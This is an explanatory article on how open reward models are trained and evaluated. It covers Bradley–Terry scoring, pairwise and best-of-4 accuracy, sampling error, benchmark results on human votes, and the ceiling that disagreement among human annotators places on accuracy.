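# How accurate are open reward models at predicting human preferences, and how much headroom remains?

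## What is a reward model, and how is its accuracy measured?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. Most reward models for text are language models adapted to score writing instead of producing it. Developers use them in place of human judges because training a chatbot requires scoring far more answers than a team of people could read. A reward model is open if anyone can download and run its weights, the learned numbers that define the model.

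Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, the language model, now called the policy model, generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the policy model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The method suits qualities that people can recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as tone.

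*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes other uses of reward models. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score, without any change to the language model's weights. Developers also use reward models to filter training data by sampling many answers, ranking them by score, and training the next model on the best.

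Current training runs still use open reward models this way. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training an assistant, takes its reward in the RLHF stage from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and applies a penalty that grows with the answer's length. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences, but the RLHF training does not use the collection's human labels. The recipe leaves out prompts that test instruction-following, because the reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer met a complex set of constraints. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without a reward model. Its developers could check every training answer by program, and they wanted to keep the noise of a learned score out of the training signal. Reward models are therefore best suited to tasks that no program can check, where their errors are also hardest to notice.

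### Training on preference pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label can come from a person, another language model or an automatic check. Labellers often rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

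To turn pairs into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength $p$, and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item of strength 3 should beat an item of strength 1 three times out of four. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, and divides top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$, the formula becomes

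$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A score difference of 0 means a 50% chance that a judge prefers the first answer. A difference of 1 means 73%, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 3 means 95%.

A reward model's predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. The constant could even vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit, because the two answers in a training pair always share a prompt. A score of 4.48 therefore means nothing by itself. Comparing it with a score from another reward model is a mistake, and comparing it with the same model's score for an answer to a different question is risky.

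Training consists of adjusting the weights so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, that amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. Its slope equals one minus the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer. A pair that the model already gets right by a wide margin hardly moves the weights, and a pair that it gets badly wrong moves them a lot. The same goes for a pair whose label is wrong, so bad labels can do more than their share of damage. When Malik and colleagues flipped preferences in a training set as a control, they got low-scoring reward models.

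Several teams have modified the loss, but no variant has become standard. Meta's Llama 2 team added a term that required a larger gap between the two responses' scores when labellers had expressed a stronger preference. The Llama 3 team dropped this term after seeing diminishing gains.

The formula is an idealisation because it assumes that each answer has a single strength, the same for all judges. If half the public likes brief answers and half likes long ones, its best fit gives the two nearly equal scores.

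Reward models come in three main forms. A classifier reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single score. An implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy model directly on preference pairs. Its score measures how much more probable the answer is under the trained model $\pi$ than under a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and equals $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\beta$ is a fixed constant. A generative reward model is a language model trained to write out a judgement before it scores an answer or chooses between answers.

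The first two are closely related. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that developers can train both on the same data with the same Bradley–Terry loss, and that the two differ only in how they compute the score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classifies both as "discriminative" because they output only numbers. Benchmark tables often also list LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted, without special training, to compare or grade answers.

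### Three answers about Schrödinger's cat

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a reward model's scores. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer says the experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The second answer changes only one word, replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" (a link between separate particles), which makes it wrong. The third answer repeats the error and adds a closing remark on how paradoxical quantum mechanics is. The open reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48, the short wrong answer 4.47 and the long wrong answer 4.66.

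| Comparison | Score difference | Implied probability that the correct answer wins | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against short wrong answer | 4.48 − 4.47 = 0.01 | 50.2% | right |
| Correct against long wrong answer | 4.48 − 4.66 = −0.18 | 45.5% | wrong |

The first comparison counts as fully correct, although a lead of 0.01 is barely better than chance. In the second, seven extra words unrelated to the error were enough to make a false answer score higher. RM-Bench tests for this weakness systematically.

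The probabilities of 50.2% and 45.5% illustrate the formula and should not be treated as forecasts. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained the model to predict ratings of separate attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and the version based on Llama 3 adds these up with fixed weights. That procedure does not ensure that a score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability. Accuracy depends only on the order of the three scores, which the formula does not affect.

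### Pairwise and best-of-4 accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. A model that guesses gets 50%. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gets one of the two cat comparisons right, which is also 50%.

Benchmarks treat tied scores differently. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, while the formula that Liu and colleagues use counts it as a failure. The choice hardly matters for classifiers, which seldom give two different answers the same score, but it matters more for LLM judges that grade on a scale from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues found that such judges often give several answers the same grade. They award half credit for a two-way tie at the top, a third for a three-way tie, and a quarter when all four answers tie.

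The other common measure, best-of-4 accuracy, uses those four answers. It is the share of prompts on which the one good answer outscores all three bad ones, and guessing gives 25%. This measure is stricter than pairwise accuracy. If the cat answers were a single item with one good answer and two bad ones, the item would count as a failure, and the good answer's narrow win over the short wrong one would get no credit.

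If a reward model is right on 90% of pairs and its three comparisons on a prompt were independent, it would get all three right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But all three comparisons use the good answer's score, so an unusually low or high score tends to make them wrong or right together. This is why a random scorer gets all three right on 25% of prompts, while three independent coin tosses would all come up right only 12.5% of the time. Errors also cluster because some prompts are harder to judge than others.

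If a reward model is 90% accurate on each of the three comparisons between the good answer and a bad one, its best-of-4 accuracy must be between 70% and 90%. It is 70% if no two errors ever occur on the same prompt, and 90% if the errors always occur together. If the scores of good and bad answers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, it is about 78%.

The same reward model can score 90% on pairwise comparisons and in the high seventies on best-of-4. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, than on the original RewardBench. The original used pairs, while RewardBench 2 uses best-of-4 in most of its domains. They also made the material harder, but the change of format alone would account for some of the drop.

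### Sampling error

A benchmark contains a limited number of items, and a different draw of items would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. For a test on which each item is simply right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent items is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

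and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

An accuracy of 65% measured on 16,000 human votes has a standard error of 0.38 percentage points and a 95% interval of about ±0.7 points. An accuracy of 42% measured on 160 items has a standard error of 3.9 points and an interval of about ±8 points. One domain of RewardBench 2 has only 160 prompts, which test whether an answer obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter. Many leading reward models score close to 42% on it. The classifiers in the published list of top models score from 35% to 45%, and 160 items are too few to settle most of the differences between them.

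Averages over several domains have the same problem, because RewardBench 2 gives its six domains equal weight regardless of size. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, one of the leading open models in that list, averages 76.5%. The interval around that average is about ±2.2 points if all six domain scores are treated as plain accuracies. Five other entries have averages within 0.7 points of INF-ORM's.

The formula can also make a score look more certain than it is, because test items often come in groups. A benchmark may include several pairs from one prompt. RM-Bench gets nine comparisons from each prompt by pairing three versions of the chosen answer with three of the rejected one. A model that misjudges one of the nine is likely to misjudge others, so they carry less information than comparisons from nine separate prompts would. On one reading-comprehension test with grouped questions, Miller found that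 accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

Two reward models tend to get the same items wrong, so comparing them item by item removes much of the chance variation they share and makes smaller differences detectable. On the 160-item domain, two models near 42% would need to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignored this pairing. With pairing, about 8 points are enough if the correlation between their results is 0.5.

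### Votes and verified answers

Adding items to a benchmark reduces sampling error but doesn't change what the labels measure. The labels in a human-vote benchmark record which of two answers people chose, while those in a verified-answer benchmark record whether an answer is correct or follows a rule. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that contains both kinds of label.

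The researchers took the votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous language models and votes for one. They kept 16,038 of these comparisons, from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages. Such data is appealing because ordinary users write the prompts and judge the answers. The researchers leave out ties when they compute accuracy, so the number of items is smaller than 16,038 and the interval is a little wider than ±0.7 points.

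The verified half uses five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following. Language models wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the tests' own checking programs marked every answer as right or wrong. Each pair contains a correct answer and an incorrect one from the same language model. These labels don't depend on an answer's style, but they measure human preference only indirectly, by assuming that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

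Checks vary in strength. A program can determine whether a text avoids the letter "u", but it can also pass a multiple-choice answer that reached the right letter by luck. Partly for that reason, Frick and colleagues discard most prompts on which fewer than a tenth of the answers were correct. For factual questions, Malik and colleagues used two language models, GPT-4o and Claude, as the check and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. This check is much weaker than a unit test, and some errors that both models share must remain in the labels.

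In the cat example, the result can depend on the kind of label. Under a verified label, the long answer is wrong, so a reward model that ranks it first fails. A voter who does not know the physics might well pick the long answer because it seems more thorough. The label would then be reversed, and the same score of 4.66 would count as a success.

The gap between a score and 100% therefore means different things on the two kinds of test. A perfect reward model would score 100% on a verified-answer benchmark, except where the checks are wrong, but it would score lower on a human-vote benchmark because people disagree. Suppose 73% of people would choose the same answer in each pair, as a true score difference of 1 implies. A reward model that always picked the majority's choice would match 73% of individual votes, and no model could do better. An accuracy of 65% would then be 8 points below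 the maximum, compared with 35 points on a test with correct verified labels.

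## How often do open reward models agree with people's votes?

In 2024, the best open reward model matched 66.6% of the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE. A model from 2025 reached 77.3%, and an experimental version of it reached 79.8%. Most other open models, including some from 2026, score between 60% and 65%. On a smaller set of more recent votes, a well-regarded open model from the same family as the 2025 model matched only about 62%.

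### The 2024 scores

Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 votes so that 20 popular language models appeared about equally often. To make the comparisons hard, they favoured models that had already gone through some form of RLHF, because they expected those models' answers to be harder for reward models to judge. The 20 include GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They then removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and drew the final 16,038 votes from the rest. A little over half of the prompts are in English. The next most common languages are Chinese and Russian, with about 1,800 prompts each.

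They tested thirteen open reward models, several LLM judges, and a baseline that prefers the longer answer. The table shows a selection. Rank correlation measures how closely a scorer's ranking of the 20 language models matches the ranking from the votes, and equals 1 when the two are identical.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of LLM judges | 68.6% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.7% | 0.96 |
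| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 0.81 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| Longer answer wins | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

Athene-RM-70B was more than three points ahead of the best open model outside the Athene family. Four people worked on both the benchmark and the Athene models, so Athene-RM-70B is not a fully independent entry. The other eleven open models scored between 56.6% and 62.9%. Five of them did worse than the length baseline, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest model in the test.

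Some of those low scores may be due to a weaker preference for longer answers. On the votes where people chose the shorter answer, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was the most accurate scorer, at 62.7%, compared with 55.8% for Athene-RM-70B and 39.2% for Starling-RM-34B. This subset penalizes any scorer that has correctly learned that voters usually like longer answers. Still, it shows that favoring longer answers can give a reward model higher accuracy on PPE than ignoring length would.

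The best LLM judges beat Athene-RM-70B by up to two points, but most judges scored below it. The judges' scores also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o mini matched 66.5% of votes with one standard judging prompt and 62.8% with another, a gap as large as the one between Athene-RM-70B and Starling-RM-34B.

Mathematics was the only subject where the best judges clearly outperformed the open reward models. The ensemble matched 73.6% of votes on maths prompts and GPT-4o matched 72.6%, perhaps because a judge that writes out its reasoning can check the working. Athene-RM-70B did better on maths than on the whole set, matching 68.6% of votes, but eight of the other twelve open reward models did slightly worse. Athene-RM-70B matched between 66% and 67% of votes on coding prompts, hard prompts and easy prompts.

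### Skywork-Reward-V2 and later models

The largest improvement came in 2025, when Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) released eight classifier reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on tens of millions of preference pairs whose labels people and language models had cleaned up together.

| Base model | Parameters | Accuracy on PPE votes |
|---|---|---|
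| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 65.3% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1, experimental version | 8 billion | 79.8% |

The smallest of these scores slightly higher than two well-known 70-billion-parameter reward models, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which both score 64.2%. The 1.7-billion-parameter version matches GPT-4o's score as a judge.

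Accuracy rises gradually with model size until the last step, where the gain differs sharply between the two base models. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters adds 1.1 points with Qwen3, while going from 3 to 8 billion adds 8.2 points with Llama. All the models except the experimental version learned from the same 26 million pairs, so the difference has to come from the base model or the training run. The Llama jump is unusual and accounts for most of the gap between the 2025 record and all other results.

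The training pool combined more than 40 public sources, and PPE's votes have been public since 2024, so the two may overlap. Overlap alone would not explain why one base model gained so much more than the other. Votes cast after the developers assembled their training data would be a better test of these models.

Open models from 2026 have not come close to 77.3%. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on 186,000 answers graded by how the user reacted in the next message, rather than on preference pairs. Its models with 4 and 8 billion parameters match 61.6% and 62.5% of PPE's votes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that produces a spread of possible scores for each answer, because people judge the same answer differently. The model's two versions reach 62.5% and 63.0%. The highest score in that paper's comparison is 70.6%,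 from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, but the comparison does not include the Llama version.

Both teams were testing a new method on a modest amount of data, so their results don't show that progress has stopped. One of the two diffusion models was trained on 273,000 preference pairs, about a hundredth as many as Skywork-Reward-V2. Small score differences between papers also mean little, since even the same model's score can vary. Eurus-RM-7B, an older open model, scores 62.0% in the original PPE results and 59.6% in the comparison by Wang and colleagues.

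An overall score can also hide large differences between languages. *Open Rubric System* (2026) gives results for the Chinese part of PPE, where InternLM2-20B-Reward matches 69.4% of votes, compared with 61.0% on the whole set. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matches 62.4% on the whole set but 43.3% on the Chinese part, which is worse than guessing.

The same paper includes two new test sets with human labels, one of questions and one of writing tasks. InternLM2-20B-Reward scores 67.8% on the questions and 60.3% on the writing tasks, while LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 59.1% and 29.7%. A score as low as 29.7% means either that the model's preferences in writing run opposite to the labellers' or that something went wrong in how the researchers ran it.

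### A check on more recent votes

The most informative recent test is in *DualEval* by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. They needed a reward model to score answers from 18 leading language models. To validate it, they checked how often it predicted the winner in Arena comparisons where a person had chosen one answer. They also ran an open model on the same pairs.

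The open model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which supplies the reward in the *Rufus-Air* recipe. The proprietary model was Arena's own, a classifier built on Qwen3-32B that Arena trained on more than five million human preference pairs.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Arena's proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Maths | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
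| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |
| All pairs pooled | 891 | 61.9% | 75.3% |

The samples are small, so the 95% interval around the open model's coding score runs from about 50% to 64%, and the model may be hardly better than guessing on coding. The proprietary model's lead is well outside sampling error for coding, maths and everyday requests. For other expert knowledge, the lead is only 6 points, which could be due to chance.

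The open model's pooled accuracy of 62%, give or take 3 points, is clearly below its 70.6% on PPE. Any of several differences between the two sets could explain the drop. More than half of the new pairs use expert prompts, and the language models that wrote the answers are newer and may be closer in quality. The everyday prompts come from a release of 135,634 votes on 53 language models, which *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) dates to April to July 2025, so the votes are probably too recent to be in Skywork-Reward-V2's training data. Li and colleagues did not test the Llama version that scores 77.3% on PPE, so its accuracy on these pairs is unknown.

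Arena's model had advantages that an outside developer would find hard to match. It has four times as many parameters, and Arena, which collects the votes, used five million pairs, while the public release has only 135,634 votes. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from size and how much from data. But Arena's model can predict about 75% of the votes, so disagreement among voters does not limit every model to 62%, and much of the open model's error on these pairs is avoidable.

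Other tests on recent votes have used LLM judges instead of reward models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites an Arena analysis of 1,460 English comparisons from 2026. Even when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. The table covers different votes, so this figure does not contradict the 75%, but it suggests that Arena votes are still not easy to predict, even for more capable judges.

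Some papers report much higher agreement with people, usually on easier comparisons. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", some with open weights, which answer multiple-choice questions about a text with a probability, without generating text. Unlike a reward model, they take both answers as input at once. They matched people's choices 80% to 86% of the time on 313 human judgments from MT-Bench, a 2023 test, with a sampling error of about 4 points either way.

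MT-Bench compares language models of very unequal strength, so the better answer is often obvious. It also barely separates good reward models from weak ones. The scores of the same 14 reward models span 18 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer, but only 6 points on the MT-Bench votes.

### Accuracy on pairs and accuracy on rankings

GPT-4o disagreed with nearly one in three PPE votes, yet it ranked the 20 language models in almost the same order as the voters did. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of any scorer on individual votes and still had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the voters. The length baseline was more accurate than the Skywork model, but its rank correlation was only 0.34.

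This can happen because a ranking averages over many comparisons, and averaging cancels errors that fall evenly on both sides. Suppose language model A wins a share $w$ of the votes against language model B. Suppose also that a scorer agrees with the vote at the same rate $a$ whichever of the two won. The share of comparisons in which the scorer prefers A is then

$$q = wa + (1-w)(1-a)$$

which one can rearrange as

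$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a-1)\left(w-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $a$ is above one half, the scorer's errors shrink A's lead but never reverse it. If A wins 60% of the votes and the scorer agrees with 65% of them, the scorer rates A higher in 53% of comparisons. That lead is easy to miss in a small sample. The scorer puts A ahead overall about 73% of the time with 100 comparisons and about 97% of the time with 1,000. Each language model in PPE appears in about 1,600 comparisons.

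Averaging does not help if the errors favour one side. Suppose B's answers are longer and the scorer tends to score longer answers higher, so it agrees with 80% of the votes for B but only 55% of the votes for A.

| | Even errors | Errors that favour B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with votes for A | 65% | 55% |
| Agreement with votes for B | 65% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Comparisons in which the scorer prefers A | 53% | 41% |

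Both scorers are equally accurate, but the second puts B ahead, and extra comparisons only make that wrong order more certain. The length baseline has this problem because some language models consistently write more than others. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B made more mistakes, but they must have fallen fairly evenly across the 20 language models.

Han and Kim found both patterns among current LLM judges. They had five judges decide each of 4,000 Arena comparisons of nine language models twice, swapping the order of the answers. Agreement with individual votes was low for every judge, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is partly because the judges could declare a tie, while the voters in this sample had always picked a winner.

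The rankings varied far more than the agreement on single votes would suggest. Han and Kim measured them with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.89, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna reached 0.17. Before collecting the verdicts, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the median would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67. With only nine systems, putting four more pairs in the wrong order lowers tau from 0.89 to 0.67. GPT-6 Luna's low score is harder to attribute to chance, because the model favoured Anthropic's models much more than the voters did.

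They also measured how many verdicts it takes to recover the voters' preference between two systems, using 23 pairs in which the voters had a clear favourite. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts on 22 of those pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight of them. A judge that shares the voters' average preferences can therefore be less noisy than the voters. GPT-6 Luna failed to recover the voters' preference on 16 of the 23 pairs at every sample size they tried, up to 100 verdicts.

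*DSArena* (2026) found a similar mismatch between people and three LLM judges on 500 comparisons of data-analysis reports. People more often chose reports with richer visuals, while the judges gave more credit for formal validation and heavy tool use. The resulting rankings agreed only moderately.

Accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to which evaluator will rank systems best. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports that ordering evaluators by their agreement with single human judgments gives a substantially different result from ordering them by how well they rank whole systems.

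The strong rank correlations found for open reward models in 2024 may not hold for today's language models. Li and colleagues ranked their 18 language models by reward-model scores alone and compared the results with Arena's public leaderboards. With the proprietary reward model, the rank correlation was 0.85 for coding, 0.86 for maths and 0.87 for other expert knowledge. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the correlations were 0.51, 0.54 and 0.25. On everyday requests, the two reward models' rankings had a correlation of only 0.25 with each other. Each ranking used at least 200 prompts with an answer from every language model, so random error is unlikely to explain such large gaps. The open model seems to give some language models' answers higher scores for qualities that voters do not value.

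For best-of-N sampling, the relevant figure is a reward model's accuracy on single comparisons, not how well it ranks systems. All N answers come from the same language model, so there are no systems to rank and nothing to average over.

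## How often do people agree with one another, and what ceiling does that set?

In the best-known studies, two people comparing the same pair of answers make the same choice on 63% to 90% of pairs. Much of that range comes from study design. Agreement is higher when one answer comes from a much stronger language model than the other, and lower when people may call a tie. Disagreement limits the accuracy a reward model can reach, but that ceiling is usually higher than the agreement rate.

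### Measured agreement

| Data | People compared | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | Left out | about 63% |
| InstructGPT | Training labellers with each other | No separate figure | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | New labellers with each other | No separate figure | 77.3% |
| MT-Bench, first question | Experts with each other | Counted | 63% |
| MT-Bench, first question | Experts with each other | Left out | 81% |
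| Chatbot Arena | Voters with experts | No separate figure | 72.8% to 83.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Experts with each other | No separate figure | 79.4% to 89.8% |

The HH-RLHF figure measures how often Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who had produced the data, on about 320 test pairs that both groups labelled (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Wang and colleagues, who built the diffusion reward model, mistakenly cite it as agreement among the dataset's annotators. With so few pairs, the figure has a 95% interval of about ±5 points. The researchers also suspected that the sample was poor, because their reward models scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

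Anthropic chose the crowdworkers mainly by the quality of their writing, not by how often they agreed with anyone, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. It did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with broken web links. The 63% agreement rate may reflect this recruiting method as much as differences in taste.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A second group, who came from the same vendors but didn't take the screening test, agreed with one another more often, at 77.3%. The test measured sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences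 of different groups, which does not necessarily make people agree.

Measured agreement depends on how ties are treated. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 experts, mostly graduate students, compared six language models' answers to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties removed a third of the comparisons and raised agreement from 63% to 81%. Guessing would give 33% with ties and 50% without, so MT-Bench's 63% is 30 points above chance, while HH-RLHF's 63% is only 13 points above. PPE also excludes ties, so 81% is the more relevant MT-Bench figure.

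The Arena figures come from comparisons between models of unequal strength. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), researchers randomly selected 160 comparisons of GPT-4 Turbo with either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley relabelled them without knowing which model had written which answer, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. Against Llama-2-13B, Arena's voters chose GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time and one of the students chose it 89.4% of the time. Two people who picked GPT-4 Turbo at those rates without reading the answers would agree on about 75% of comparisons. The voters and that student agreed on 72.8%. The other five agreement rates in the study are 4 to 12 points above baselines calculated the same way, so most of the raw agreement comes from the mismatch between the models.

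Agreement also depends on the task. *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction-following, collected four preferences on each pair from native English speakers with university degrees. Agreement between each annotator and the other three averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task.

The highest published agreement figures describe data from which the developers have removed most of the disagreement. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which helped to train several leading open reward models, have three to five annotators for most items. Their developers report a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, in which a disagreement twice as wide on the rating scale counts four times as much. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024), annotators compared pairs of responses by choosing among six strengths of preference, with no option for a tie. Kappa for the raw choices was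 0.489. The team then kept only the three most similar choices for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs on which those three were more than two steps apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

The other HelpSteer datasets were filtered in a similar way. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.791 after about half of all annotations were excluded. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs, again after keeping only the closest three of five choices. This selection would raise agreement even if all five choices were random. These kappas show that the remaining labels are consistent, but they don't show how often two people agree on an ordinary pair.

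### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the first answer in a pair, and the label is the choice of one person drawn at random. The best possible accuracy is then $\max(p, 1-p)$, the share who prefer the more popular answer. Two people drawn at random agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, the chance that both prefer the first answer or both prefer the second.

Let $d$ be the distance between the majority's share and one half. For a single pair, the best accuracy is then $\frac{1}{2}+d$ and the chance of agreement is $\frac{1}{2}+2d^2$. Averaging over all the pairs in a test gives the ceiling $c$ and the overall agreement $a$:

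$$c = \tfrac{1}{2} + \overline{d} \qquad\qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\overline{d^2}$$

The ceiling depends on the average of $d$ and the agreement on the average of $d^2$, so one does not determine the other. But the agreement does confine the ceiling to a range:

$$a \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The lower limit holds because $d$ is at most one half, so $2d^2$ is never larger than $d$. A test reaches this limit if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. The upper limit holds because the average of the squares of a set of numbers is at least the square of their average. A test reaches it if every pair splits in the same proportion.

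| Two people agree on | Lowest ceiling | Pairs that produce it | Highest ceiling | Pairs that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 26% unanimous, 74% evenly split | 75.5% | All split 75.5 to 24.5 |
| 75% | 75% | 50% unanimous, 50% evenly split | 85.4% | All split 85.4 to 14.6 |
| 81% | 81% | 62% unanimous, 38% evenly split | 89.4% | All split 89.4 to 10.6 |

Real tests presumably fall between the extremes. If every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 were equally common, two people would agree on 67% of pairs and the ceiling would be 75%. Other distributions of $p$ with the same agreement rate would put the ceiling between 67% and 79%.

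*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* gives an example of why the ceiling can be higher than the rate at which people agree. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees (33%), but a judge who answers A matches two of the three votes (67%). In the real data, GPT-4 matched 85% of the experts' untied votes, while the experts matched one another's only 81% of the time. GPT-4 could have done this just by siding with the majority more often than a typical expert did, and 85% is still below the highest possible ceiling of 89.4%.

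The reward models built for InstructGPT matched 72.4% of the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on, and those labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That rate of agreement is consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 72.6% to 83.6%, so better models could have gained up to 11 points. OpenAI also split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy on the fifth group was 69.6%, about 3 points lower than on labellers whose data the models had learned from.

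Agreement between two different groups gives only a lower bound on the ceiling. When Anthropic's researchers labelled the HH-RLHF sample, they were in effect predicting the crowdworkers' choices, and they matched 63% of them. An ideal model would do at least as well, so the ceiling on those pairs is at least 63%. It could be as high as 100%, because the crowdworkers could have all agreed with one another and still have disagreed with the researchers on 37% of pairs. The range of 63% to 75.5% applies only if crowdworkers agree with one another at the same rate as they agreed with the researchers.

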